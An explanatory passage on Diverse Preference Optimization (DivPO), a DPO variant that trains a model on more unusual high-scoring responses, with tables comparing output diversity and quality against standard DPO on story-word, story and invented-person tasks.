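*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps DPO's loss and changes only the training pairs. The model writes a pool of responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO would pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. The paper's method, DivPO, uses the most unusual of the high scorers as the preferred response and the most typical of the low scorers as the rejected one. A threshold, ρ, sets how close to the top or bottom score a response must be to qualify.

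In one test of DivPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's outputs were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and their quality score was 6.4% lower. They still scored higher than the starting model's outputs on both diversity and quality. The quality scores came from the same reward model used to select the training pairs, so human raters might find a different gap in quality between DivPO and DPO.

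The researchers then had the original Llama model turn each set of words into a one-paragraph story, and compared 16 stories per title:

| Source of the five words | Different words across 16 stories | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

At ρ = 10%, the stories were more varied than with DPO but less varied than with the original model. At ρ = 50%, they used 30% more distinct words than with DPO but scored about 7% lower on quality. These counts measure wording, so they don't show how much the plots differed.

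### Uniform facts and varied writing

In principle, one model could answer factual questions consistently and still write varied stories, because the ideal formula applies to each prompt separately. Developers could reward correctness on factual questions and use DivPO's preference pairs for creative ones. Training for one goal could interfere with the other, though, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. None of these studies trained a model this way and tested it on both kinds of prompt.

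A single setting for all prompts is less suitable. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary DPO made a model overconfident on multiple-choice questions, and that a higher α made its probabilities better match how often it was right, with similar accuracy. But correcting the overconfidence also means that sampled answers to factual questions will vary more wherever the model is unsure.

The best evidence that training can combine uniformity and variety comes from a task in which Lanchantin and colleagues asked for an invented person's first name, birthplace and job in a fixed format. They trained models with versions of DPO and DivPO that sampled new responses as training went on, and then drew 10,000 outputs from each:

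| | Outputs in the correct format | Different values per valid output, average of the three details | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 99.99% | 8.5% | 0.139 |
| DivPO | 99.80% | 54.1% | 0.141 |

DivPO made the details over six times as varied with almost no loss in format or quality. The task was unusually favorable because nearly any name, city or job was acceptable, and because training and testing used the same prompt.

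Long factual answers are harder to train for stability because the facts should stay the same across runs while the wording can vary. A reward for shared word sequences makes both the facts and the wording more uniform. A reward that compares only the factual claims would fit the goal better, but it would also have to check that the claims are true.
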